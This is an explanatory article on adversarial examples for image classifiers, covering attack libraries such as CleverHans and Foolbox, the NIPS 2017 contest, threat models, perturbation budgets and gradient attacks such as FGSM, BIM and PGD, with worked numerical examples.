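# Attack libraries, named attacks and competitions in adversarial example research

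## Adversarial examples and the problem of comparing results

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In a well-known example, which Kumar and Mehta reprint in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Christian Szegedy and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a school bus. People still saw a school bus, but the network, which had labelled the original correctly, labelled the altered version "ostrich". In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow claims to have coined the term and prefers a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the model classifies the input correctly. Most research has nevertheless dealt with small changes to images.

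Between 2016 and 2018, three software libraries (CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) gave researchers a shared set of attacks. Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran a contest between attacks and defences at NIPS 2017, a large machine learning conference. Both addressed the difficulty of comparing results.

### How a small change flips a label

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. The loss measures how badly the classifier does on an input whose true label is known. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label, so a probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 yields about 2.3.

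Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters: for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. The training program then moves the parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker can turn the same calculation round, leaving the parameters alone and taking the gradient with respect to the input. The result is one number per pixel, whose sign gives the direction in which to move the pixel to raise the loss and whose size gives the strength of the effect. For an input x with true label y and a small change δ, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, write the approximation (in slightly different symbols) as

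L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(x, y)

where the last term is a sum over all pixels of the change to the pixel times the gradient at that pixel. If the attacker moves every pixel in the direction of its gradient, every term in the sum is positive, and many tiny terms can add up to a large one.

A made-up classifier for handwritten digits takes images of 28 by 28 pixels, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each of the 784 pixels by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "3" if the total is positive and "7" if it is negative. Every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and a certain image of a 3 has a total of 3. If every pixel has room to move by 0.05, a twentieth of its range, against the sign of its weight, then moving them all lowers the total by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92 and flips the answer to "7". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.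 Deep networks, which pass the input through many layers of calculation, are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and two co-authors argued in an earlier paper that these networks are close enough to linear for the same build-up of small changes to be the main cause of their vulnerability to adversarial examples.

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change with an Lp norm. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares), and L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. A change of 0.3 to one pixel and 0.4 to another has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L-infinity norm of 0.4. The three norms can give very different values for the same change. Goodfellow shows a handwritten 4 under random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. The noise has an L-infinity norm of 0.3, an L2 norm of 4.8 and an L0 norm of 784, since every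 pixel has changed. The perturbation budget, usually written epsilon, is the largest change that the rules allow the attacker, measured in a stated norm.

### What the attacker wants and can see

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one. Goodfellow gives the example of a face recognition system that controls entry to a secure building. An intruder must be misidentified as someone with access, because being mistaken for another stranger would not get him in.

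Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. The attack on the made-up digit classifier, for example, used the sign of each weight. In a transfer attack, the attacker does not use the target's parameters or gradients and cannot query it. He builds adversarial examples on other models and tries them on the target, hoping that different models make the same mistakes, which they often do. In a 2016 experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, Liu and colleagues took five image networks, built untargeted adversarial images on four of them and tested the images on the fifth. Whichever network they held out classified at most 6 per cent of the images correctly.

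A query attack sends inputs to the target and uses its answers. Kumar and Mehta describe one such attack on MetaMind, an online deep learning service. A team led by Nicolas Papernot submitted inputs, trained a local network on the labels MetaMind returned, and used that network to build adversarial examples. MetaMind misclassified 84.24 per cent of them. The last step relies on transfer, but this is still a query attack because the team needed MetaMind's answers to train the local network.

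The most important defence for what follows is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples made during training. In CleverHans's version, the training program attacks the current model and then minimises the average of the losses on the original and attacked images. Researchers usually report how well a defence works as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model gets 95 of 100 test images right and an attack then changes its answer on 40 of those 95, its robust accuracy under that attack is 55 per cent.

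### A robust model or a weak attack

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no misclassified point exists within the perturbation budget. Accuracy under a particular attack only estimates this, because nobody can search all of those points for a deep network on images. An attack tries a few of them, chosen by a rule of thumb, and any input whose adversarial examples it misses counts in the model's favour. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but never too low, at least if the attack follows the rules and the test covers the same inputs. Goodfellow likewise calls published accuracies under attack "usually upper bounds".

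An attack that misses adversarial examples overstates a model's robustness, and this does more harm to comparisons than to single results. Suppose two models both classify 100 clean test images correctly, and for each model 80 of those images have an adversarial example within the budget. Both have a true robust accuracy of 20 per cent. One group's attack finds 75 of the 80, so the group reports 25 per cent. Another group's attack on the second model finds only 30, so that group reports 70 per cent. A reader comparing the two papers will conclude that the second defence is far better, although the gap comes entirely from the attack code.

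In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, first issued in October 2016 and revised until 2018, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues say they built the library because benchmarks are not comparable without a standard implementation of the attacks. They write that a good result can come from a robust model, but it can also "merely indicate a weak implementation" of the attack.

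In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov published a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it themselves. Against one version, a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM, a classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the training examples on either side), their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files. They said they had no rigorous explanation, but guessed that the nonlinear step inside the classifier was protecting it. *Wild Patterns* (2018), a history of the field by Biggio and Roli of the University of Cagliari, reports that Biggio and his co-authors evaded nonlinear SVMs and neural networks with little difficulty by following the gradient of the classifier's decision function. Šrndić and Laskov then used this attack themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. In Biggio and Roli's judgement, the original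 attack was good enough to beat linear classifiers but too simple for anything else, so its low success rate reflected the weakness of the attack.

Goodfellow, who helped to invent adversarial training, recounts that its first version made a model robust to the fast attack used in training, but other attacks that used more computation still broke it. Some defences only appear strong because of gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to the attacker. A white-box attack then fails even though misclassified inputs still lie close to the original input.

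Even careful readers could not easily correct for differences in attack code. Rauber and colleagues complained in 2017, when CleverHans already existed, that the code for most known attacks was either unavailable or available for only one deep learning framework (software for building neural networks, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch). When an attack had two implementations, they often differed in many details, so results reported for the same attack in two papers could come from different procedures.

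A shared library removes that source of confusion, but a model may still score well only because the attack was weak. Papernot and colleagues therefore claim too much in the CleverHans report when they write that researchers who use the library can be assured that high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model. Their sample sentence for reporting a result gives an accuracy of 97.9 per cent against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, with epsilon at 0.3. Another group could reproduce that number and still not know how the model would fare against an attack that takes a hundred steps. Rauber and colleagues more cautiously advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful change that any of them finds for each input, as an approximation to a true minimum that is "close to impossible" to find in practice.

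### The earlier code from Cagliari

Shared attack code existed before CleverHans. Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016), in *AdversariaLib*, describe an open-source Python library from the University of Cagliari that was, to the best of their knowledge, the first of its kind. Their paper came out in November 2016, a month after the CleverHans report, but the project's download page, SourceForge's *AdversariaLib* (2013), gives a registration date of 1 August 2013.

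AdversariaLib came out of work on spam and malware filters, which routinely face adversaries. The user writes a setup file and runs one script, which splits the data into training and test sets, trains a classifier on each training set, attacks it and stores the results. The library came with one attack, the gradient method that Biggio's group had published in 2013. It could also simulate an attacker with limited knowledge by training a surrogate classifier on similar data labelled by the target, then attacking the surrogate. As a demonstration, Corona and colleagues trained a linear SVM to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 step by step until the SVM classified it as a 7, though it looked nothing like one.

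The same laboratory maintained ALFASVMLib, a Matlab library that Kumar and Mehta list beside AdversariaLib. It implements label-flip attacks, in which the attacker corrupts the training data by mislabelling some examples and leaves the test inputs unchanged. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues trained an SVM on 200 points from two classes with a curved boundary between them. Flipping 20 well-chosen labels raised its test error from 2.5 to 21.75 per cent. Such attacks are a real threat wherever outsiders supply training labels, but they are a form of poisoning, which is a different problem from adversarial examples, so the library could not help researchers compare robust accuracies.

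Researchers on deep networks wrote new libraries even though AdversariaLib was free to download and open to extension. Biggio and Roli do not quite explain why, but their history suggests an answer. The two lines of work began from different premises, since Biggio's group wanted to evade detectors and Szegedy's group wanted to understand what deep networks learn. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting the background or the shape of the object to change. The change was almost invisible, and this surprise attracted a large new community. According to Biggio and Roli, that community rediscovered much that security researchers already knew, including attacks through surrogate classifiers and iterative gradient-based attacks.

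There was probably a practical obstacle too. Durusau (2015), in the blog post *AdversariaLib*, copied the library's feature list, which limits its evasion tests to SVMs and neural networks with one hidden layer. Anyone with a deep image network would have had to connect it to the library first. This plausibly put people off, though that is an inference.

The Cagliari group later adopted the newer tools. In *secml*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019) present a successor library that wraps many of the CleverHans attacks and runs them alongside the group's own. They say the other popular libraries attack deep networks almost exclusively, whereas theirs also covers SVMs, random forests and poisoning.

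### The main tools and contests

In 2017 Kumar and Mehta could list several open-source packages and still call benchmarks for performance against an adversary an open problem. Many more packages followed. A survey of Python software, *Machine Learning in Python* (2020), lists CleverHans, Foolbox, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, DEEPSEC and AdvBox. *AdvSecureNet* (2024), the paper for a toolkit that spreads the work over several graphics processors, adds AdverTorch. With the contests and the later benchmarks, the main dates are these:

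- 2016: CleverHans, a library of reference implementations of attacks, written in TensorFlow.
- 2017: Foolbox, a library that searches for the smallest successful change and works with most deep learning frameworks.
- 2017: the NIPS contest, in which Google Brain set teams' attacks against other teams' defences.
- 2018: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, IBM's library of attacks and defences.
- 2018: the Adversarial Vision Challenge, a contest whose attackers could query the defences.
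- 2018: the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge, a Google Brain contest with no norm limit on the attacker.
- 2019: AdverTorch, a library for PyTorch.
- 2019: secml, the Cagliari library, which its developers had begun more than five years earlier.
- 2020: AdvBox, a toolkit that also supports Baidu's PaddlePaddle framework.
- 2020: AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user.
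- 2020: RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences that uses AutoAttack.
- 2024: AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks the attacks themselves and compares different implementations of them.

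## Setting the attacker's limits: goal, access, distance and budget

Before running an attack from any of these tools, an evaluator has to choose a threat model, which defines what counts as success, what the attacker may use and how far he may change the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, tells researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and lists this among the points on which an error can invalidate a whole robustness claim. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the report on the NIPS 2017 contest, similarly divides attacks by the outcome the attacker wants, what he knows about the model and how he feeds data into it.

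### What counts as a success

Rauber and colleagues built five definitions of success into Foolbox, which they call criteria:

- Misclassification: the model's top label is no longer the original one.
- Top-k misclassification: the original label is not among the k labels with the highest scores.
- Original class probability: the probability of the original label falls below a chosen threshold.
- Targeted misclassification: the top label is the one the attacker chose.
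- Target class probability: the probability of the attacker's chosen label rises above a threshold.

Users can add their own criteria, though some attacks work only with particular ones. The default criterion is plain misclassification. Any input that meets the top-k or targeted criterion also meets the default, so the smallest successful change under the default is never larger than the smallest under either of the other two.

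The choice of goal matters most when many labels resemble each other, as in ImageNet, a large photograph collection with labels for many breeds of dog. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) thought it uninteresting to make a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, so they designed an attack that aims for the label the network considers least likely. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), reports both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Under a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, an undefended network's top label was right for 29.5 per cent of images, but the right label was among its top five for 57.2 per cent.

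An evaluator must also decide how to count inputs that the model gets wrong before any attack. The model in the earlier example classifies 95 of 100 images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 40 of those. The attack success rate is 42 per cent over the 95 images, or 45 per cent over all 100 if the five original errors count as successes. The 2019 guidelines therefore call for reporting accuracy on clean inputs as well.

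### What the attacker can use

In the contest report, Kurakin and his co-organisers separate white-box attacks from two kinds of black-box attack: "with probing", which covers query attacks, and "without probing", which leaves only transfer attacks. An attacker who probes may see the model's probabilities or only its top label.

A "black-box" attacker may still know a lot about the target. In the formal definitions that Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) give in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, even an attacker who cannot query the target knows its architecture and training procedure, and can draw inputs from the same distribution. He lacks the parameters, the training data and the random choices made during training. They give him the training procedure so that he knows about any defence applied in training, and in their experiments they also let him use the target's training data. The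 contest report describes the same attacker as having "limited or no knowledge". Two papers can therefore report black-box accuracy against quite different attackers.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) show how much access matters in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 87.3 per cent of clean test images correctly. Under the same seven-step gradient attack with the same budget, its accuracy was 50.0 per cent when the attack used the network's own gradients, 64.2 per cent when the examples came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0 per cent when they came from a copy without adversarial training. The last result alone would make the network look almost immune.

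In the libraries, the choice of attack mostly determines what access the attacker has to the model. Rauber and colleagues group Foolbox's attacks by whether they need gradients, scores such as probabilities, or only the final label. Foolbox can also combine the predictions of one model with the gradients of another, which allows a gradient-based attack on a model without usable gradients.

Finally, the contest report distinguishes between digital and physical attacks. A digital attacker chooses the exact numbers that enter the model, for example by uploading an image file to a web service. A physical attacker can only place objects in front of a camera or play sounds to a microphone, so conditions such as lighting and camera angle change the input the model receives. For their physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets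 with a phone and cropped the photographs automatically. A large fraction of the images still fooled the network, although the researchers had done nothing to make them robust to this process.

The standard attacks in CleverHans and Foolbox work on arrays of numbers, so they are digital unless the user adds a camera or a simulation of one. Even a digital attacker faces limits, because image files store pixel values as whole numbers between a minimum and a maximum. According to the contest report, rounding to 8 bits per value can sometimes undo an attack designed to find the smallest possible change. The CleverHans version of the one-step fast gradient sign method can clip its results to the valid range, but Papernot and colleagues describe clipping as an option the user may set.

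### How to measure the change

Foolbox's authors list four distances: L0, L-infinity, mean absolute distance and mean squared distance. Foolbox first divides each value by the width of the allowed range, so the result is the same whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. The mean squared distance between inputs x and y with N values each is

(1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

which is the square of the L2 norm of the change, divided by N. The two measures always rank changes to the same image in the same order, but the numbers are far apart. The noise on Goodfellow's handwritten 4 has an L2 norm of 4.8 and a mean squared distance of about 0.03.

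An L-infinity budget limits the change to each input value, regardless of how many values the input has. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) describes attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier, whose images have 784 values, and a road-sign classifier, whose images have 3,072. With budgets below 0.3, the adversarial examples transferred better to the road-sign model. The paper says this was probably because the same budget applied to almost four times as many values.

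L-infinity has nevertheless been the usual choice, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an argument for it. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. If two images differ by less than that in every pixel, there is no good reason to classify them differently, and an L-infinity budget limits the change to every pixel in just this way. The argument is sound, but it only supports budgets of about 1/255, and most later budgets are many times larger. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on perceptual similarity. They call the L-infinity ball (all the inputs within epsilon of the original) a natural notion and leave more comprehensive measures of similarity to future work. Tramèr and colleagues use the norm as a standard model and say that robustness under it is not an end goal for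 security.

### Where the usual budgets came from

The libraries left the value of epsilon to the user, and most users took it from earlier papers. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the usual value is 0.3 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had used 0.25. They argued in a footnote that MNIST pixels are nearly all either "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should handle changes within a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in each direction, and that people can read such images easily.

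The step from 0.25 to 0.3 has a weaker justification. In 2016 Papernot's team tried several budgets against MetaMind and reached their 84.24 per cent at 0.3, with a perturbation they described as "not affecting human recognition". Mądry and colleagues then trained and tested their MNIST network at 0.3, without giving a reason for the number in the body of their paper. It had become a convention by the time Tramèr and colleagues used it and it appeared as the epsilon in the sample sentence of the CleverHans report.

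Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust at that budget. An earlier paper had reported 70 per cent accuracy at 0.7, which they attribute to testing with only a one-step attack.

Tramèr and colleagues found that a budget of 0.3 is also easier to defend against on MNIST than it looks. In an average image, over 80 per cent of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6 per cent lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If the model first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, a change of at most 0.3 can affect only those 6 per cent, because the others cannot cross 0.5. With this rounding step, an ordinary network without adversarial training had an error rate of at most 11.4 per cent under a white-box iterative attack. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 10.7 per cent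 under the strongest attack they tried. The attacks differed, so these figures do not show which model is more robust, but they suggest that much of the success at 0.3 on MNIST comes from its near-binary pixels, which colour photographs lack.

For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues list it as an epsilon of 8, again without giving a reason. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had used 0.1, but they preprocessed the images so that the values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, which puts their number on a different scale. Anyone who copies an epsilon from one paper into another has to check the scale first.

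The ImageNet budgets are better justified. Goodfellow and his two co-authors used 0.007 in their best-known picture because this was the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after their network had converted it to real numbers. Two years later, for the physical-world paper, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried budgets from 2 to 128 out of 255 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step attack halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest budgets. At 128, accuracy was close to zero, but people could not recognise the images either. The researchers limited all further experiments to 16 or less because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all, and the attacks still cause many errors. Their paper on adversarial training gives results at 2, 4, 8 and 16, and Tramèr and colleagues used 16/256. The contest, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio organised, drew its budgets from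 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255.

Only one of Kurakin's two reasons concerns the people who look at the images. The other is that the budget should be large enough for attacks to work on undefended models, which is useful in an experiment but does not describe any real attacker. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) turns this second reason into a rule that sets epsilon to the smallest value at which an undefended model's accuracy under attack falls below 1 per cent. Researchers can then set comparable budgets for very different kinds of change, such as to the brightness of pixels and to their position. However, the budget also depends on the strength of the attack and the choice of undefended model, and the rule does not ensure that people would still read the image correctly. Under the 2019 guidelines, authors should justify any Lp bound they use, which the papers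 behind the 0.3 and 8/255 budgets mostly did not do.

### Failure within a budget or the smallest change

Once the norm is fixed, a benchmark can ask how often the model fails within a given epsilon, or how small a change is enough to make it fail. A fixed-budget test asks how often. For n inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ and a classifier f, the quantity it tries to measure is

A(ε) = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

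This is the true robust accuracy. A minimum-norm test, which Rauber and colleagues chose for Foolbox, looks for the smallest successful change to each input and averages over the inputs:

ρ(xᵢ) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ

R = (1/n) · Σ ρ(xᵢ)

A linear model is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose that a classifier multiplies three features by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. A certain input has a total of 0.7. If the attacker moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight, the total falls by ε × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5ε, so it reaches zero at ε = 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. For the L2 norm the best direction is along the weights themselves, whose length is √(4 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 2.29, and the smallest change has length 0.7 / 2.29 ≈ 0.31. If he may alter only one feature, he should take the one with weight 2 and lower it by 0.35.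 Each of these changes brings the total exactly to zero, provided the features have room to move:

| Best change for | Change to the three features | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | −0.20, +0.20, −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 3 |
| L2 | −0.27, +0.13, −0.07 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 3 |
| One feature only | −0.35, 0, 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |

A fixed-budget test in the L-infinity norm at ε = 0.1 can lower the total only to 0.35, so the input counts as robust. At ε = 0.3 the total can fall to −0.35, and the same input counts as a failure. A minimum-norm test reports the distance at which the total reaches zero, 0.2, and the reader can work out both results from that number.

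CleverHans and Foolbox each use one of these two approaches in their version of the fast gradient sign method. In CleverHans, the user supplies an epsilon and the attack takes one step of that size. In Foolbox, the attack computes the same direction and then searches along it for the smallest step that succeeds, so the user doesn't need to supply an epsilon. The libraries' reporting rules differ accordingly. Papernot and colleagues ask for the values of all attack parameters, including epsilon, while Rauber and colleagues ask for the criterion, the distance and any non-default settings, but not a budget.

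A fixed budget suits adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues train a model to minimise the highest loss that an attacker can cause within a set of allowed changes, so testing with the same set measures what they trained for. However, researchers must justify their choice of epsilon. The minimum-norm approach doesn't need an epsilon, but it still requires choosing a norm. When an attack fails on some inputs, those inputs have no distance to include in the average, so many researchers report the median, which is well defined as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs.

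### Robust accuracy at every budget

The two approaches meet in a curve. An input survives a budget of ε exactly when its smallest successful change is larger than ε, so

A(ε) = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which ρ(xᵢ) > ε

Accuracy under attack, plotted against ε, starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. A fixed-budget test measures the curve's height at one value of ε. The median distance is the budget at which the curve passes 50 per cent, and the average distance R is the area under the curve, if inputs that the model already gets wrong count as distance zero. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses this area to compare attacks, because a better attack against the same model finds smaller changes and so leaves less area under the curve.

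A single number can mislead in a comparison of two models' robustness. Suppose the smallest changes that fool model A on four images are 0.02, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.30, while those for model B are all 0.04. At ε = 0.03, robust accuracy is 50 per cent for model A and 100 per cent for model B. At ε = 0.05, it is still 50 per cent for model A but zero for model B. Model A has the higher average smallest change, at 0.10 against 0.04, but the medians are equal.

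*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy against budget for eight CIFAR-10 models under several attacks, and concludes that a comparison at one budget cannot fully show how a model performs. That is surely right, but such curves are still not the norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes accuracy at a fixed budget as the standard evaluation and argues for the full curve, which it computes with minimum-norm attacks. These take less computation because they find one distance per input, and those distances give the whole curve, whereas a fixed-budget attack normally has to run again at each epsilon.

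The curve can also reveal some weak attacks. Every change allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one, so true robust accuracy can never rise with ε. Yet when Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested a one-step attack on an undefended ImageNet network, accuracy rose from 27.2 per cent at a budget of 8 to 29.5 per cent at 16. The larger step did less damage because the attack tries only one point, usually at the edge of its budget, and does not search the space within it. Under the 2019 guidelines, evaluators should check that the attack's success increases with the budget and that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing when the allowed change is very large.

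The same weakness probably explains why, when Kurakin and colleagues kept epsilon fixed during adversarial training, the network became robust only to that value. They had to draw a random epsilon for each example instead. The result is odd because a network that resisted every change up to 16 would also resist every change up to 8. Mądry and colleagues trained with a many-step attack at one fixed budget and found that accuracy at smaller budgets was as good or better. On MNIST, however, accuracy dropped sharply at budgets slightly above 0.3, the value used in training.

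A test at a single epsilon therefore favours models trained at that epsilon. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a model without adversarial training collapsed under attack, one trained at 0.1 was moderately robust, and one trained at 0.2 held up well even at higher budgets. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper for the leaderboard of that name, repeats a complaint by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini that DEEPSEC tested defences with excessively large perturbations and under threat models they were not trained for. Low scores in such a test may show only that a defence fails outside the limits its designers set.

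## Choosing attacks: the named methods and how each works

After choosing the goal, the norm and the budget, an evaluator still needs a method for finding misclassified inputs. Among the attacks that became standard in the libraries, FGSM, BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM are fixed-budget attacks, which try to maximize the model's loss within the budget. L-BFGS, JSMA, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the elastic-net method are minimum-norm attacks. All nine use the model's gradients, unlike SPSA, which is a fixed-budget attack, and the Boundary Attack, which is a minimum-norm attack.

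### A single step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every input value by the whole budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. This is the best L-infinity attack on a weighted sum of the inputs. Logistic regression turns such a sum into a probability, so FGSM is exact for it, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. Their logistic regression model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on clean digits and 99 per cent on digits altered by FGSM with epsilon at 0.25. The attack needs only one backward pass through the network (the calculation that yields the gradients), so it is fast enough to run inside adversarial training.

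On deep networks FGSM is only an approximation, and it gets worse farther from the original image. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, on 1,000 images it had classified correctly. With a budget of 16 out of 255, FGSM fooled the network on 72.3 per cent of the images, while ten smaller steps fooled it on all of them.

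Two papers examined how linear networks are between an image and its adversarial example, and their findings can both be true. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the straight line from test images to adversarial examples found by their own attack. The network's raw score for the target label changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divides the input space into regions within which a network is exactly linear. It reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction is less linear than a random one. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation of adversarial examples. It does refute the strict version, but a network can pass through many of these regions and still be nearly linear overall.

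The FGSM formula in the CleverHans report is different. Papernot and colleagues print

x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL(x, y)

without the sign function. For two pixels with gradients of 0.002 and −0.5 and an epsilon of 0.3, the original FGSM moves both by 0.3. The printed formula moves them by 0.0006 and 0.15, and with larger gradients it would exceed the budget. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the report attributes the method to Goodfellow and colleagues and calls it by its usual name. Foolbox offers the unsigned step as a separate method, the Gradient Attack, and searches along the gradient for the smallest step that succeeds, so the scale of the gradient does not matter. A third version divides the gradient by its L2 length, so that the change has an L2 norm of exactly epsilon. Dong and colleagues call it the fast gradient method (FGM), while the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep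 Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives the name as "Fast Gradient L2".

### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in their physical-world paper, repeats FGSM with a smaller step α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x₀ = x

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, y)) )

If a pixel's value has moved more than ε from the original, Clip sets it to the nearest edge of the allowed range. Clip also keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step and took either ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was fewer, which comes to 20 steps when ε is 16. They chose this rule so that the image could reach the edge of the allowed range without too much computation.

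A made-up model with two inputs shows why it helps to recompute the gradient. Its score is 0.5 − x₁·x₂, which the attacker wants to make negative. He starts at (0.5, −0.1), where the score is 0.55, and may change each input by up to 0.6, with no other bounds. The gradient of the score is (−x₂, −x₁), or (0.1, −0.5) at the start, so he should decrease x₁ and increase x₂. FGSM changes each by the full 0.6 in one step and lands on (−0.1, 0.5), where the score is again 0.55. Decreasing x₁ lowers the score only while x₂ is negative, and the step took x₂ far past zero.

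BIM with steps of 0.2 goes as follows:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

After the first step, x₂ is positive, so the attack reverses direction on x₁. From the third step on, clipping holds x₂ at its limit of 0.5 while x₁ keeps rising. The final score is the lowest possible within the budget. Five steps of 0.12, which just add up to the budget, would have failed. The first step would have moved x₁ the wrong way and the other four could not have made up the distance, so the attack would have ended at (0.86, 0.5) with a score of 0.07.

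Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues use it, applies the same update but starts from a random point within the budget. They write the clipping as a projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. The attack can also restart from several random points, and an input then counts as misclassified if any run succeeds.

A single random start can do worse than BIM. In the two-input example, a run with steps of 0.2 that begins at (0.1, −0.5) ends in the opposite corner of the allowed square, at (−0.1, −0.7), where the score is 0.43. Every small move from there that stays within the budget raises the score, so the attack is stuck. Restarts help because some runs are likely to begin in a better place.

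Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart but at similar losses, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better points, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. The experiment supports this for the networks they tested, but it covers few images, and they concede that isolated points with much higher loss could exist that gradient methods would not find. More steps and restarts together lowered accuracy on their adversarially trained MNIST network, from 93.2 per cent with 40 steps from one start to 89.3 per cent with 100 steps from each of 20 starts. The stronger version needs 2,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM, which left accuracy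 at 95.6 per cent.

All of these attacks have targeted versions, which subtract the gradient of the loss for the target label instead of adding the gradient for the true label. One is Kurakin and colleagues' iterative least-likely class method, which targets the label that the network gives the lowest probability. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the untargeted attacks as "undoing training", whereas this one lowers the loss on a wrong label, as training would if that label were correct. Kurakin and colleagues' paper on adversarial training at scale reports that the network misclassifies more than 99 per cent of the images this method produces.

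### Momentum for attacks that must transfer

Iterative attacks are strong against the model whose gradients they use, but their examples often fail on other models. Dong and colleagues built examples on Inception v3 and tried them on Inception v4. FGSM's examples fooled Inception v4 in 28.2 per cent of cases and BIM's in only 22.8 per cent, although BIM's had fooled Inception v3 every time. As BIM took more steps, its examples transferred less well. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, because the attack adapts to peculiarities of the first network that other networks do not share.

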